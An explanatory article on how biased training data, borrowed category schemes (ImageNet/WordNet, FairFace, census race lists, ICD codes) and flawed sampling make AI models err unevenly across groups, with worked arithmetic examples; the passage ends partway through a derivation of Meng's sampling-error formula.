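# Bias in AI training data: how categories and samples misrepresent people, and how the errors become norms

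## What it means for training data to be biased

Training data is biased when the examples a computer system learns from make it systematically wrong or unfair about some of the people an institution uses it on. The examples may leave those people out or describe them wrongly. They may also accurately record how badly those people were treated in the past. Banks use AI systems to judge loan applications, universities use them to predict which students will struggle, and hospitals use them to read scans.

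*Training data* are the examples from which a system learns. Most carry a *label*, the answer that the system should learn to reproduce, such as "repaid" or "defaulted" for an old loan, or a human grader's mark for an exam answer. A training program works through the examples and produces a *model*, a mathematical function that takes a new case and returns an answer. The *target population* is everyone the finished model will make predictions about. Nearly all models partly mirror the statistics of the past cases they were trained on, as Fazelpour and Danks (2021) observe in *Algorithmic bias*, so they tend to carry over whatever is wrong with those cases.

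### Learning by lowering an average

Training begins with a model whose internal numbers, its parameters, are more or less arbitrary. The model returns an answer for an example, and a *loss function* turns the distance between that answer and the label into a number, small for a good answer and large for a bad one. The program averages the losses over the examples, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average, makes the change, and repeats the cycle many times. For *n* examples with inputs *x* and labels *y*, a model *f* and a loss function ℓ, the quantity that training lowers is

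R(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Nothing in this formula refers to who the examples are about. But if they fall into groups, one can rewrite the same average group by group, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, do:

R(f) = Σ (n_g / n) × R_g(f)

Here n_g is the number of examples from group *g* and R_g is the average loss within that group. The adjustments to the parameters split by group in the same way, so a group's influence on the model is proportional to its share of the data.

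Suppose 95% of cases come from group A, where the model errs 2% of the time, and 5% from group B, where it errs 30% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.9% + 1.5% = 3.4%. A developer who looks only at the total sees 96.6% accuracy. In 10,000 cases, though, the model makes 190 mistakes about the 9,500 people in A and 150 about the 500 people in B.

Training can make this worse. If error rates stand in for losses, a change to the model that cuts A's error from 2% to 1% and raises B's from 30% to 45% lowers the average to 3.2%, so a procedure that lowers the average will accept it. This trade arises only where the model cannot serve both groups well, and a flexible model with informative inputs sometimes can. The model also has few examples of group B to learn from. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*,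 point out that this is true even when developers sample the population perfectly. A group that makes up 5% of the population will make up 5% of the sample, and the model will probably be less reliable for it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give the example of non-native speakers who use speech recognition.

Wang and colleagues looked for the effect in answers to the California Science Test, which human raters had marked from 0 to 2. Pupils still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, and their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the total. For each of five questions, the researchers trained a language model on a small sample to imitate a shortage of data. The models agreed with the human raters on 89% to 94% of answers, but on all five questions they widened the gap between English learners'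 and other pupils' chances of a top mark, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. The effect is small given the deliberately severe shortage, and the design cannot separate two causes, the small number of English learners and the rarity of top marks among them. Still, the gap widened every time, and the accuracy figures did not show it.

One remedy is to report the worst group's result beside the average. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) goes further and treats accuracy on the worst-served group, 70% in the example above, as the quantity to maximise. But results for small groups are unstable. If a test set of 1,000 cases contains 50 from group B and the model gets 15 of them wrong, the data are compatible with a true error rate from about 17% to 43%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds that audits that compare single figures with a fixed cut-off raise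 false alarms about small groups and miss real differences between large ones.

### Two kinds of error

Even a separate error rate for each group combines two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a report of something absent, such as a disease in a healthy patient, and a *false negative* is a failure to report something present. How much each matters depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of a group who have the thing in question.

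*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports results for a medical-imaging model in a subgroup of men with a high body-mass index. The model was 89% accurate. It cleared 95% of the men who did not have the condition but found only 10% of those who did. These figures are consistent with a base rate of about 7%, which gives roughly the following counts for every 1,000 such patients.

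| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports it | 7 (true positives) | 47 (false positives) | 54 |
| Model does not report it | 63 (false negatives) | 883 (true negatives) | 946 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 70 out of 1,000. The *false negative rate* is the share of real cases that the model misses, 63 out of 70, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of unaffected people whom it wrongly flags, 47 out of 930, or 5%. A program that declared all these men healthy would have been right 93% of the time, making it more accurate than the model. The model's 10% detection rate is uncertain by ten points either way, but no value in that range would make it a useful test for these patients.

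Base rates also affect how often a model's positive reports are correct. For example, a model might miss 20% of people who have a condition and wrongly flag 10% of those who don't, in each of two groups. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second have the condition, 89% of positive reports will be correct in the first group, compared with 47% in the second.

This arithmetic lay behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes both sides. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had wrongly rated black defendants high-risk twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that among defendants rated high-risk, about the same proportion of each race went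 on to be rearrested. Both statements were true. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups and also have the same proportion of its high-risk ratings prove correct in each group. Anyone using such a score therefore has to choose between the two standards of fairness, even after collecting more of the same data.

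### The statistical sense and the social sense

In ordinary speech, a biased judge is an unfair one. A statistician who calls an estimate biased means only that it misses the true value in a consistent direction, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) treats both as deviations from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal, and the same system can meet one standard and fail another.

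Training data can easily be statistically biased without being unfair. A model trained on readings from badly calibrated factory sensors will mispredict when machines need maintenance, but no group of people is worse off than any other. Danks and London describe a self-driving car that learns only from Pittsburgh's streets and picks up local driving habits. Its model of driving is biased for the United States as a whole but not for Pittsburgh. They add that developers might skew data on purpose. For example, a model that allocates health care will affect the population's future health, so its developers may prefer training examples that reflect the distribution they want rather than the existing one.

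Conversely, accurate data can be objectionable. Mitchell and colleagues imagine that we could measure crime perfectly. The data would have no statistical bias, but they would still reflect social conditions, including decisions about which acts count as crimes. A policy based on them could deepen a disadvantage that policymakers wanted to reduce.

Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives a real example that involves no machine learning. In the 2020/2021 school year, Toronto-area school boards used a list in which every name was correct to assign online pupils to virtual classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and the pupils whose surnames began with Z were overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian.

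*A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) states that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, but the perfectly measured crime figures are a counterexample under its own definition. It defines statistical bias as a difference between a model and the real-world data, and those figures contain no such difference. The claim could hold if a different "true value" were chosen, for instance the crime rate that a fairer society would have. But nobody can observe that rate, and choosing it is already a moral judgement.

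### The stages at which bias enters

In June 2020 an image-sharpening tool turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded to the criticism by writing that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and added that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. In the 2021 version of *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag criticized the remark for treating data as a finished object, separate from the process that produced it, though they did not call it false.

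They illustrate the problem this causes with two invented colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds more records of women's heart attacks, and the model improves. A co-worker finds that his hiring model rates women as less suitable, adds many more women's applications, and sees no change. His labels are ratings that people gave to past candidates, and the new applications have the same kind of ratings.

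The framework uses a sampling function *s* to represent which people enter the data, and measuring functions *r* and *t* to represent how facts about them become recorded inputs and labels. Collecting more examples changes only *s*, so it cannot fix a problem in *r* or *t*.

The original framework has six sources of harm, roughly in the order a developer meets them. *Historical bias* exists before anyone collects data, because the world itself is not as people think it should be. Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate, but people could still reasonably object to it. *Representation bias* occurs when the sample contains too few people from some group for the model to work well on them. A model trained on data from Boston may work badly in Indianapolis, or in Boston itself if the data is thirty years old. *Measurement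 bias* comes from the choice of what to record, since many inputs and labels are *proxies*, quantities that stand in for something nobody recorded. If managers watch one factory's workers more closely than another's, they will count more mistakes there, even if the work is equally good.

The other three arise after the data exist. *Aggregation bias* comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same reading means different things. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differ in complex ways across ethnicities and between the sexes, so a single model may suit no group well even if the training data contain equal numbers from each. *Evaluation bias* comes from testing on unsuitable examples or with an unsuitable score. In one common collection of test photographs for face analysis, 4.4% of the images showed dark-skinned women, so a program that failed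 on all of them could still have scored 95.6%. *Deployment bias* comes from using a model for something other than its purpose, as when courts deciding the length of a sentence consult a tool meant to predict reoffending.

The 2021 version adds a seventh source, *learning bias*, for choices in the training procedure that widen differences already in the data. For example, compressing a model to save memory tends to erase what it learned about rare cases first. Stinson argues on similar grounds that algorithms themselves can be biased, so that LeCun's remark describes only one of several sources of bias. The categories overlap, and most of them can affect a single system at once.

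Skewed data may also have an effect that error rates do not capture. The patterns a model extracts can become a standard for what counts as normal, and institutions then judge people against that standard. Pasquinelli and Joler (2021) state the strongest form of this claim in *The Nooscope Manifested*, writing that "the institutional norm has become a computational one".

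## Choosing the categories that become labels

Before anyone can label examples, someone has to choose the labels. Developers usually adopt a *taxonomy*, a fixed list or tree of categories, that other people created for other purposes, such as counting a population or billing an insurer. A model trained on examples labeled this way can sort people only into those categories, even when none of them fits.

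### How a dictionary became a training set

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her team presented ImageNet in 2009. It holds 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, and a lot of later work on image recognition built on it. Members of the team have since reviewed its pictures of people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports on that review and also explains how the collection came about.

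The ImageNet team began by taking its categories from WordNet, a database of English that Princeton researchers started in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, one for each concept, and links the sets by the relation "is a", as in "a coffee table is a table". The team kept only the nouns, assuming that nouns name things a picture can show. But the resulting categories included "policyholder" and "great-niece", which a picture can't show.

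The team then searched for pictures of each concept on several image search engines, adding related terms and translating the queries into other languages to get more variety. Most of the pictures still came from Europe and the United States.

Only about 10% of the pictures that search engines returned were correct, so people had to check them. The ImageNet team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a concept, its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked every picture that contained the concept. A picture entered ImageNet once enough workers agreed on it, and the team required more agreement for concepts that were harder to recognise.

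The workers were checking pictures against categories, but nobody had asked them whether the categories made sense for photographs. Yang and colleagues note that people also tend to say "yes" when asked whether a picture contains something, and that search engines favour the most distinctive pictures. A search for "Bahamian" brings up people in traditional costume. A worker who confirms those pictures has done the job properly, but a model trained on them learns to associate Bahamians with traditional costume.

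### The person categories under review

In their 2019 essay *Excavating AI*, Crawford, a technology scholar, and Paglen, an artist, examined the part of ImageNet that sorts people. They found that it labelled a child in sunglasses "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person" and a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat "snob". Other categories included Kleptomaniac, Schizophrenic and Bad Person, along with many racist and sexist slurs.

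Beyond criticising offensive labels, "Excavating AI" argues that the makers of an image training set build in assumptions at three layers: the taxonomy, the individual categories and the labelled pictures. Its example is JAFFE, a 1998 set of photographs in which ten Japanese women pose seven facial expressions. The taxonomy presupposes that a photograph of a face can show an emotion. The list of categories presupposes that there are six emotions worth telling apart, plus a neutral state. The label "angry" on a picture presupposes that the woman is angry, when she is acting angry on request.

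ImageNet's team took its hierarchy of categories from WordNet and left it unchanged. WordNet's editors had filed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", and "bisexual" under "sensualist". Crawford and Paglen compare this with the Library of Congress, which shelved books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes" until 1972.

To show what a model learns from such labels, Crawford and Paglen trained one on the person categories alone and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*, where visitors could upload a photograph and read the label it received. This demonstration is weak evidence about products in use. Most research used a subset of 1,000 categories from an annual competition. Crawford and Paglen write that the subset left out the person category, but Yang and colleagues count three person categories in it, all harmless (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball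 player). Still, the full set had been open to anyone for a decade.

Yang and colleagues examined 2,832 person categories. In 2009 the team had dropped every concept whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but many offensive terms remained. Twelve graduate students from four countries then read the list and marked a category as unsafe if it was offensive in itself or could give offence when applied to a stranger's photograph. They marked "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" as unsafe for the second reason. Crowd workers rated the remaining categories from 1 to 5 for how easy they were to picture. The median rating was 2.60, and the researchers advised against training on any category rated below 4.

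| Result of the review | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but too hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Fit to keep | 158 | 133,697 |
| Total examined | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

Fewer than 6% of the categories survived. The researchers acknowledge faults in the rating, which was based on how easily people could imagine each category. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 because raters could readily imagine one, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from other girls or women. "Cotter", a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70 while "peasant" scored 3.36, probably because fewer raters knew the word "cotter". Even good categories had a narrow range of pictures. Most of those under "mother" showed women holding children.

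In one experiment, they trained a model on 143 of the safe categories and compared its accuracy with the ratings of how easy each category was to picture. It got 63.8% right on the categories that were easy to picture and 53.0% on the rest, and the correlation was weak (0.23). "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, had a rating of only 2.5, yet the model recognised it 89% of the time, because the search engines had returned pictures of ancient artefacts and some workers had let them through. High accuracy on a label therefore doesn't prove that the label describes anything about a person, since the model may only have learned what search engines return for a word.

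The team announced that it would remove about half of the pictures of people. In a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed this but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" could solve the deeper problem. The two sides disagree less on this than it seems, since Yang and colleagues also wondered whether "Queen of England" or "bridegroom" should be a category for visual recognition at all.

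### Four official lists and where they went

WordNet is a scholarly list, but many of the categories that most shape data about people come from governments and professions. Race is the best-documented case. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, decides which racial categories federal agencies use. For *FairFace*, a collection of 108,501 faces meant to be racially balanced, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) started from the Census Bureau's version of those categories: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. They treated Latino as a race, although US statistics had long handled it as an ethnicity. They split off Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian because these groups "look clearly distinct". They then dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they had found very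 few examples, which left seven groups.

The categories changed meaning between the census and FairFace. Since 1960, when it began mailing out forms, the Census Bureau has relied on people to state their own race. In FairFace, three crowd workers guessed the race of the person in each picture. If two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three more workers tried, and if they disagreed too, the researchers discarded the picture. *One Label, One Billion Faces (2021)* describes this as the normal practice in computer vision, where researchers take loosely defined categories, partly from the US census, and observers apply them.

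Programs have since replaced some of the observers. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M (2025)* adds race labels to a very large collection of captioned web pictures. Its method searches the captions for terms such as country names, assigns each country to a region using a United Nations scheme, and has three AI models classify the picture. A picture captioned "India" counts as an example only if all three models label it "South Asian". The paper acknowledges that it is "impossible to create an objectively valid set" of such categories, and reports that the rate of agreement varies considerably between categories.

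Datasets that label sex have copied the two categories traditionally used in identity documents, M and F, without taking the labels from the documents themselves. UTKFace, a set of 20,000 faces from 2017, stores 0 for male and 1 for female, and *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies (2020)* objects that this rules out non-binary people by definition. The international passport standard also allows an X, which a label limited to 0 and 1 cannot record. Gender classifiers, whose error rates later became a public issue, learned from labels like these.

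Computer vision borrowed its skin colour categories from dermatology. In 1975 Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale to predict how a patient's skin would react to ultraviolet treatment. It originally covered white skin, and dermatologists later added two types for brown and black skin, so it distinguishes dark skin less finely than light skin. Researchers then used its six types to measure appearance. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning (2021)*, crowd workers assigned a Fitzpatrick type to people in 15,762 photographs. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets (2022)* reports that someone else reduced the scale to two values, "light" and "dark", and used software to estimate which applied to faces in FairFace.

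The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a rival scale, released by Google in 2022, with ten shades and finer divisions among darker skin tones. Kärkkäinen and Joo's objections to using skin colour as a stand-in for race still apply to it. Lighting changes the colour that a camera records, and lightness is a single dimension. In their measurements, lightness could not be used to distinguish East Asian faces from white ones.

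Health data take their categories from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which began in the 1890s as a list of causes of death and is now maintained by the World Health Organization. American hospitals assign its codes to visits largely to get paid. A developer who wants a model to recognise diabetes can use every record with a diabetes code as a positive example, but this also adopts the ICD's boundaries for the disease. Those boundaries change between editions. When American hospitals switched editions in October 2015, the number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,000 to about 68,000, and anyone who trains a model on records from both before and after the switch has to translate between the two sets of codes.

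### What goes wrong when people do not fit

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied such schemes in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). Their main cases include the International Classification of Diseases and apartheid South Africa's racial register. They write that an ideal classification follows one consistent principle, has categories that do not overlap, and covers everything, but that they had never found a working system that met all three conditions. Working systems are compromises between people who want different things from them, and users stop noticing a compromise once forms, budgets and software depend on it. The people harmed are those who fit the categories badly. Bowker and Star use "torque" for the twisting of a life that an official category does not match, as when South African officials assigned members of one family to different races.

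A standard classifier takes for granted the very conditions that Bowker and Star could not find in practice. For each of its categories *k* it computes a raw score *z*, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The sum runs over all the categories, so the probabilities always add up to 1, and they depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a face doesn't closely resemble any in the training data, and its scores for three categories are −4, −7 and −7. The first category gets a probability of 91%, the same as if the scores were 9, 6 and 6. Given a photo of a Native American woman, a FairFace model will put her into one of its seven groups, perhaps with high confidence. Developers can add an "unsure" category or let the model decline to answer, but they have to plan for it.

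Forced choice also happens earlier, when people fill in the labels. The federal standard of 1977 told officials to put a person of mixed descent in the category that best matched how the community saw them. The 1997 revision let people tick several boxes, and according to ABC News' *Under Trump, census eyes sweeping plan to omit immigrants, race data* (2026), 33.8 million Americans were doing so by 2020. FairFace, however, returned to assigning each face a single race. Its rule for disagreements and the three-model rule for LAION-400M both discard the people whom observers find hard to place, so models train on the easy cases but are then used on everyone.

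The harm from merging groups into one category is harder to detect. Suppose a system is wrong 2% of the time for 900 people and 22% of the time for another 100, making 18 errors in the first group and 22 in the second. A category that combines them shows 40 errors among 1,000 people, or 4%. An auditor who compares it with a category where the error rate is 4% for everyone will find no disparity, although a tenth of the people in the merged category suffer more than half of its errors. The auditor can't break the figures down by group, as they could with an ordinary average, because nobody recorded the groups.

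The Census Bureau classifies people who report a Lebanese, Iranian or Egyptian origin as White. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) puts their number in 2024 at 3.1 million by stated ancestry alone, or 5.2 million if birthplace, language, family ties and answers about race also count. An audit that relies on the census categories cannot show whether a system works worse for them. The FairFace dataset has a separate Middle Eastern category, so the same man can be labeled White in a hospital's data and Middle Eastern in the data that trained its camera software.

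Researchers often merge groups for good reasons. Kärkkäinen and Joo merged their finer groups back together when they tested on other datasets, because those datasets had coarser labels. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition (2024)* reduced FairFace's nine age bands to five, which put 60-year-olds and 90-year-olds in the same band. Researchers who compare datasets tend to end up using the coarsest categories among them.

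A category can also remain in data after the thinking behind it has changed. The ICD listed homosexuality as a disorder until the World Health Organization adopted its tenth edition in 1990. The tenth edition had a separate code for Asperger's syndrome, which the eleventh includes in autism spectrum disorder. Old records keep the old codes, so a model trained on them learns distinctions that doctors have given up. A count of autism cases can also jump in the year the codes change, even if the children are no different.

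Finally, auditors cannot check how a dataset represents a group that nobody has labelled. When Yang and colleagues wanted to check the make-up of ImageNet's remaining pictures of people, they began with eleven attributes that American anti-discrimination law protects: race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, gender, sexual orientation, disability, age, military history and family status. They judged that a photograph can show only colour, gender and age. For gender they offered "male", "female" and "unsure", and used "unsure" both for blurry pictures and for people whose appearance did not fit the other two labels. They were right to leave the other eight attributes uncoded, since a stranger's guess at someone's religion, for example, would be unreliable, but this means that ImageNet could be balanced on only three of the eleven.

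Training methods that need no group labels, such as the one Hashimoto and colleagues proposed, can reduce the problem by limiting the model's error on the examples it handles worst, but a regulator cannot use them to find out which people those examples describe.

### Disability as the hard case

These faults might be repaired by adding missing categories, splitting merged ones, or asking people directly. Philippa Duell-Piening, a scholar of disability and human rights, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026) that such repairs may not work for disability, even if done well.

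Her argument starts from the United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people, which defines disability as the result of a long-term impairment meeting barriers in the surroundings or in other people's attitudes. Disability therefore depends partly on buildings, forms and employers. A wheelchair user may face no barrier in one office and be unable to enter the next. A yes-or-no column headed "disabled" leaves out these barriers, and the usual substitute, health data, records only the impairment.

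The category "disability" covers deafness, schizophrenia, missing limbs and much else, and people who share a condition still differ widely. Splitting the category gives groups so small that a training procedure may treat their members as outliers, but keeping it whole merges people who have little in common. Rare combinations of traits also make people easy to identify, and many people have good reasons not to disclose a disability. Duell-Piening doubts that some groups can be sampled representatively without intrusive data collection, and mentions another researcher, Wald, who has suggested building systems that adapt to the individual user so that no one has to classify the user.

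This is a persuasive argument that more data will not fix everything, but a weaker one against collecting any. To test whether its speech recogniser works for people who stutter, a company needs only volunteers and a count of errors, not a general theory of disability. Such a test can show that a product fails, although it will not make the training data representative, and the results may be uncertain because they rest on only 50 people. Duell-Piening herself notes that the committee that monitors the convention has mostly supported gathering disability data as a means of fighting discrimination. Even with adaptive systems, someone has to compare groups to check that the systems adapt equally well for everybody.

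### Why auditors still need a common list

The strongest defence of official categories is that people fighting discrimination asked for them. OMB wrote the 1977 standard largely because agencies had to enforce new civil rights laws (Federal Register, 2024). An agency cannot show that an employer or a lender treats groups differently if every office counts different groups. Likewise, a buyer cannot compare two AI vendors' errors if one reports them for "Asian" users and the other for "South Asian" and "East Asian" users.

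Shared categories can also help reveal mistaken assumptions. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, reports an example from the sociologist Paul Starr. When death rates rose among Americans without a college education, statistics showed that the rise was among white people, although many people would have supposed that the dead mostly belonged to minorities.

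A developer can record race to compare a model's error rates without having the model predict race. Kärkkäinen and Joo observed in 2019 that most commercial services had already withdrawn their race classifiers. Yang and colleagues went further by deciding not to publish their labels for individual pictures. They planned a tool that would let users draw a balanced selection instead. Much of the criticism in *Excavating AI* is about using categories to judge the person in the picture, and it applies less strongly to categories used only to check the system.

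The American list is now in dispute. In March 2024 OMB merged the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin into one and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. OMB's stated purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), is to keep federal data comparable. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race and Ethnicity* (2026) explains that many Hispanic and Middle Eastern respondents had been ticking "some other race", which left officials unsure whom they were counting.

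The 2024 standard is still officially in force, but its adoption is stalling. OMB (2025) confirmed that the standard still applied when it extended two deadlines in September 2025. The law firm Ogletree gives the new deadline for full compliance as 28 September 2029, six months after the original one, though some later summaries still give the original date. In March 2026 OMB gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans, but did not change the compliance date. The Census Bureau said in a notice dated 11 May 2026 that it would use the 1997 categories in its American Community Survey. Talking Points Memo reports that this applies to the 2027 survey, which was to have introduced the new categories.

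Two federal lists will probably be in circulation for years, and recording the finer one is safer. A developer can count Middle Eastern respondents as White to match older data, but cannot separate them out later if they were recorded only as White, except by asking them again. Converting answers to the older categories is still imperfect, because a person who answers only "Hispanic or Latino" to the single question has given no race under the old rules.

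The federal government has also proposed to stop collecting some data on race, ethnicity and sex. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, voted 2–1 to advance a plan to end the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their staff. Those reports cover about 50 million workers. In September the Census Bureau published a draft rule that would remove race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, which it said should be "colorblind". Neither proposal was final by mid-November.

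Supporters of the change object to the government sorting citizens by race at all. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, calls the 2024 standard an apparatus on which "state-sanctioned racism is built". Whether a state should classify its citizens is a moral question that error rates can't settle. In practice, though, deleting the category in the example of the 900 and the 100 leaves all 22 errors in place and makes them impossible to find.

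Axios reports in *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) that the American Community Survey would still ask about race. But that survey is a sample, and statisticians use the full census to check whether such samples match the population.

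## Checking whether a sample can stand for a population

After choosing categories, a developer needs examples for them and has to ask whether the people in those examples represent the target population. Statisticians have studied this question for more than a century, mostly to estimate averages, such as the share of voters who support a candidate. A model instead makes predictions about individuals, so some of the statisticians' warnings apply directly to training data and others apply only under certain conditions.

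### Where people drop out of the data

Developers draw examples from a *sampling frame* because they cannot draw them directly from the target population. The frame is the list or source through which they can reach people, such as a hospital's records or a website's users. *Coverage error* arises when the frame leaves out part of the target population. *Non-response* occurs when some of the people selected from the frame never answer. Developers also remove people when they clean the data by deleting records that look incomplete, duplicated or hard to label. FairFace, for example, discarded photographs because observers could not agree on a person's race. If a person's chance of getting through any of these steps is related to what the data measure, the result is *selection bias*.

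Losses at each step of building a dataset multiply, so a group's share of the data can fall well below its share of the population even if no single step looks drastic. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population. The sampling frame covers 80% of the group and 95% of everyone else. Of those covered, 20% of the group and 30% of the others respond. Cleaning then keeps 85% of the group's records and 95% of the rest. The group makes up about 11% of the finished dataset.

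Real projects often filter their data several times. Lefeuvre, Combemale and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories*, imagine researchers who want to study active open-source software. They take a public archive, keep the projects that someone has changed since the start of 2023, divide these into two groups by number of contributors, and draw 10,000 at random from each. Each intermediate collection is a sample of the one before it and the sampling frame for the next. The researchers can compare any two of these collections statistically, but only on characteristics they have recorded, and a match on one characteristic does not imply a match on another. They cannot do this for the first step, from all software to the archive, because they have no access to private projects, so for that step they have to argue from general knowledge.

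The best-known sampling failure is the *Literary Digest* poll on the 1936 American presidential election. The magazine mailed about 10 million ballot cards, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registers, and nearly 2.4 million came back. According to the website History Matters, the final count was 1,293,669 for the Republican, Alf Landon, and 972,897 for Franklin Roosevelt, who won the election with about 61% of the vote. The usual textbook explanation is that the mailing list was skewed, since people with cars and telephones were richer and supposedly voted Republican.

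Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested this explanation with a May 1937 Gallup poll that asked people whether they had received a *Digest* card and whether they had returned it. He estimates that 54% of car and telephone owners voted for Roosevelt. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters on the mailing list returned their cards, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. Lusinchi attributes 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error in Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote to the list and 13.7 to non-response. That division is uncertain because it depends on what 764 people remembered, and an earlier rough calculation from the same poll attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to non-response. Both analyses found that Roosevelt would have led if everyone on the mailing list had replied. *Roosevelt Predicted to Win* (Lohr and Brick, 2017) found that reweighting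 the cards by how people had voted in 1932 would also have put him ahead, but with a very large error remaining.

### Three meanings of "representative"

Dataset makers use the word "representative" to mean several things. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) read 140 papers that introduced datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. Of these, 93 cited the variety of cases covered, 25 cited a match with the population's proportions, and some cited both. Twelve called their data representative without giving a reason.

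No sample can match a population on every characteristic and every combination of characteristics, and nobody could check that it did, as Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*. Many people picture a representative sample as a miniature of the whole country, with the same share of women, farmers and pensioners. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær promoted samples of this kind in the 1890s. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman avoided the problem of matching every characteristic by defining a representative *method* of sampling instead of a representative sample.

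A sample is representative in Neyman's sense if every member of the population has some chance of entering it and the researcher knows that chance. The chances need not be equal. Suppose a population has 900,000 people in group A and 100,000 in group B, and a researcher draws 500 at random from each. Each person sampled from A had a 1 in 1,800 chance of selection and so stands for 1,800 people, while each person sampled from B stands for 200. If 60% of A and 30% of B are vaccinated, a simple average of the sample gives about 45%, but weighting each person by the number they stand for gives about 57%, which is the correct rate. A particular sample can still be off by chance, but the researcher can calculate the typical size of the error. Non-response undermines this calculation because the researcher does not control who answers.

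A second meaning is *coverage of every subgroup*, in whatever proportions. The sample just described has good coverage because it contains 500 people from B, where a proportional sample of 1,000 would contain about 100. It is therefore much better for measuring how often a model fails for B. But coverage becomes impractical when the subgroups are combinations of traits. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations, and most samples will have nobody in some of them. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard stress that coverage and proportionality conflict, so dataset makers should state which one they wanted.

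The third meaning of "representative" is *fitness for a stated purpose*. Data that give a poor estimate of how many people are ill may still show that illness is rising. Anyone who calls a dataset representative in this sense has to name the population, the quantity and the use. Otherwise, users tend to assume it suits their own purpose too.

### How a tiny correlation spoils a huge sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, set out to answer a question that government statisticians had raised: is a small random survey more trustworthy than a huge dataset that nobody drew at random? His answer begins with an exact formula for the error of a sample average, meaning the sample's average minus the population's:

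error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample. The standard deviation σ measures how much people differ in the quantity of interest. It is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question on which the population is evenly split. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity. It is zero if people with high and low values are equally likely to be included.

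The formula follows from algebra alone, without assumptions about how the data came about. Let R be 1 for everyone in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be the quantity. The sample average is the population average of R × Y divided by f, the population average of R. Subtracting the population average of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation between R and Y times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula.

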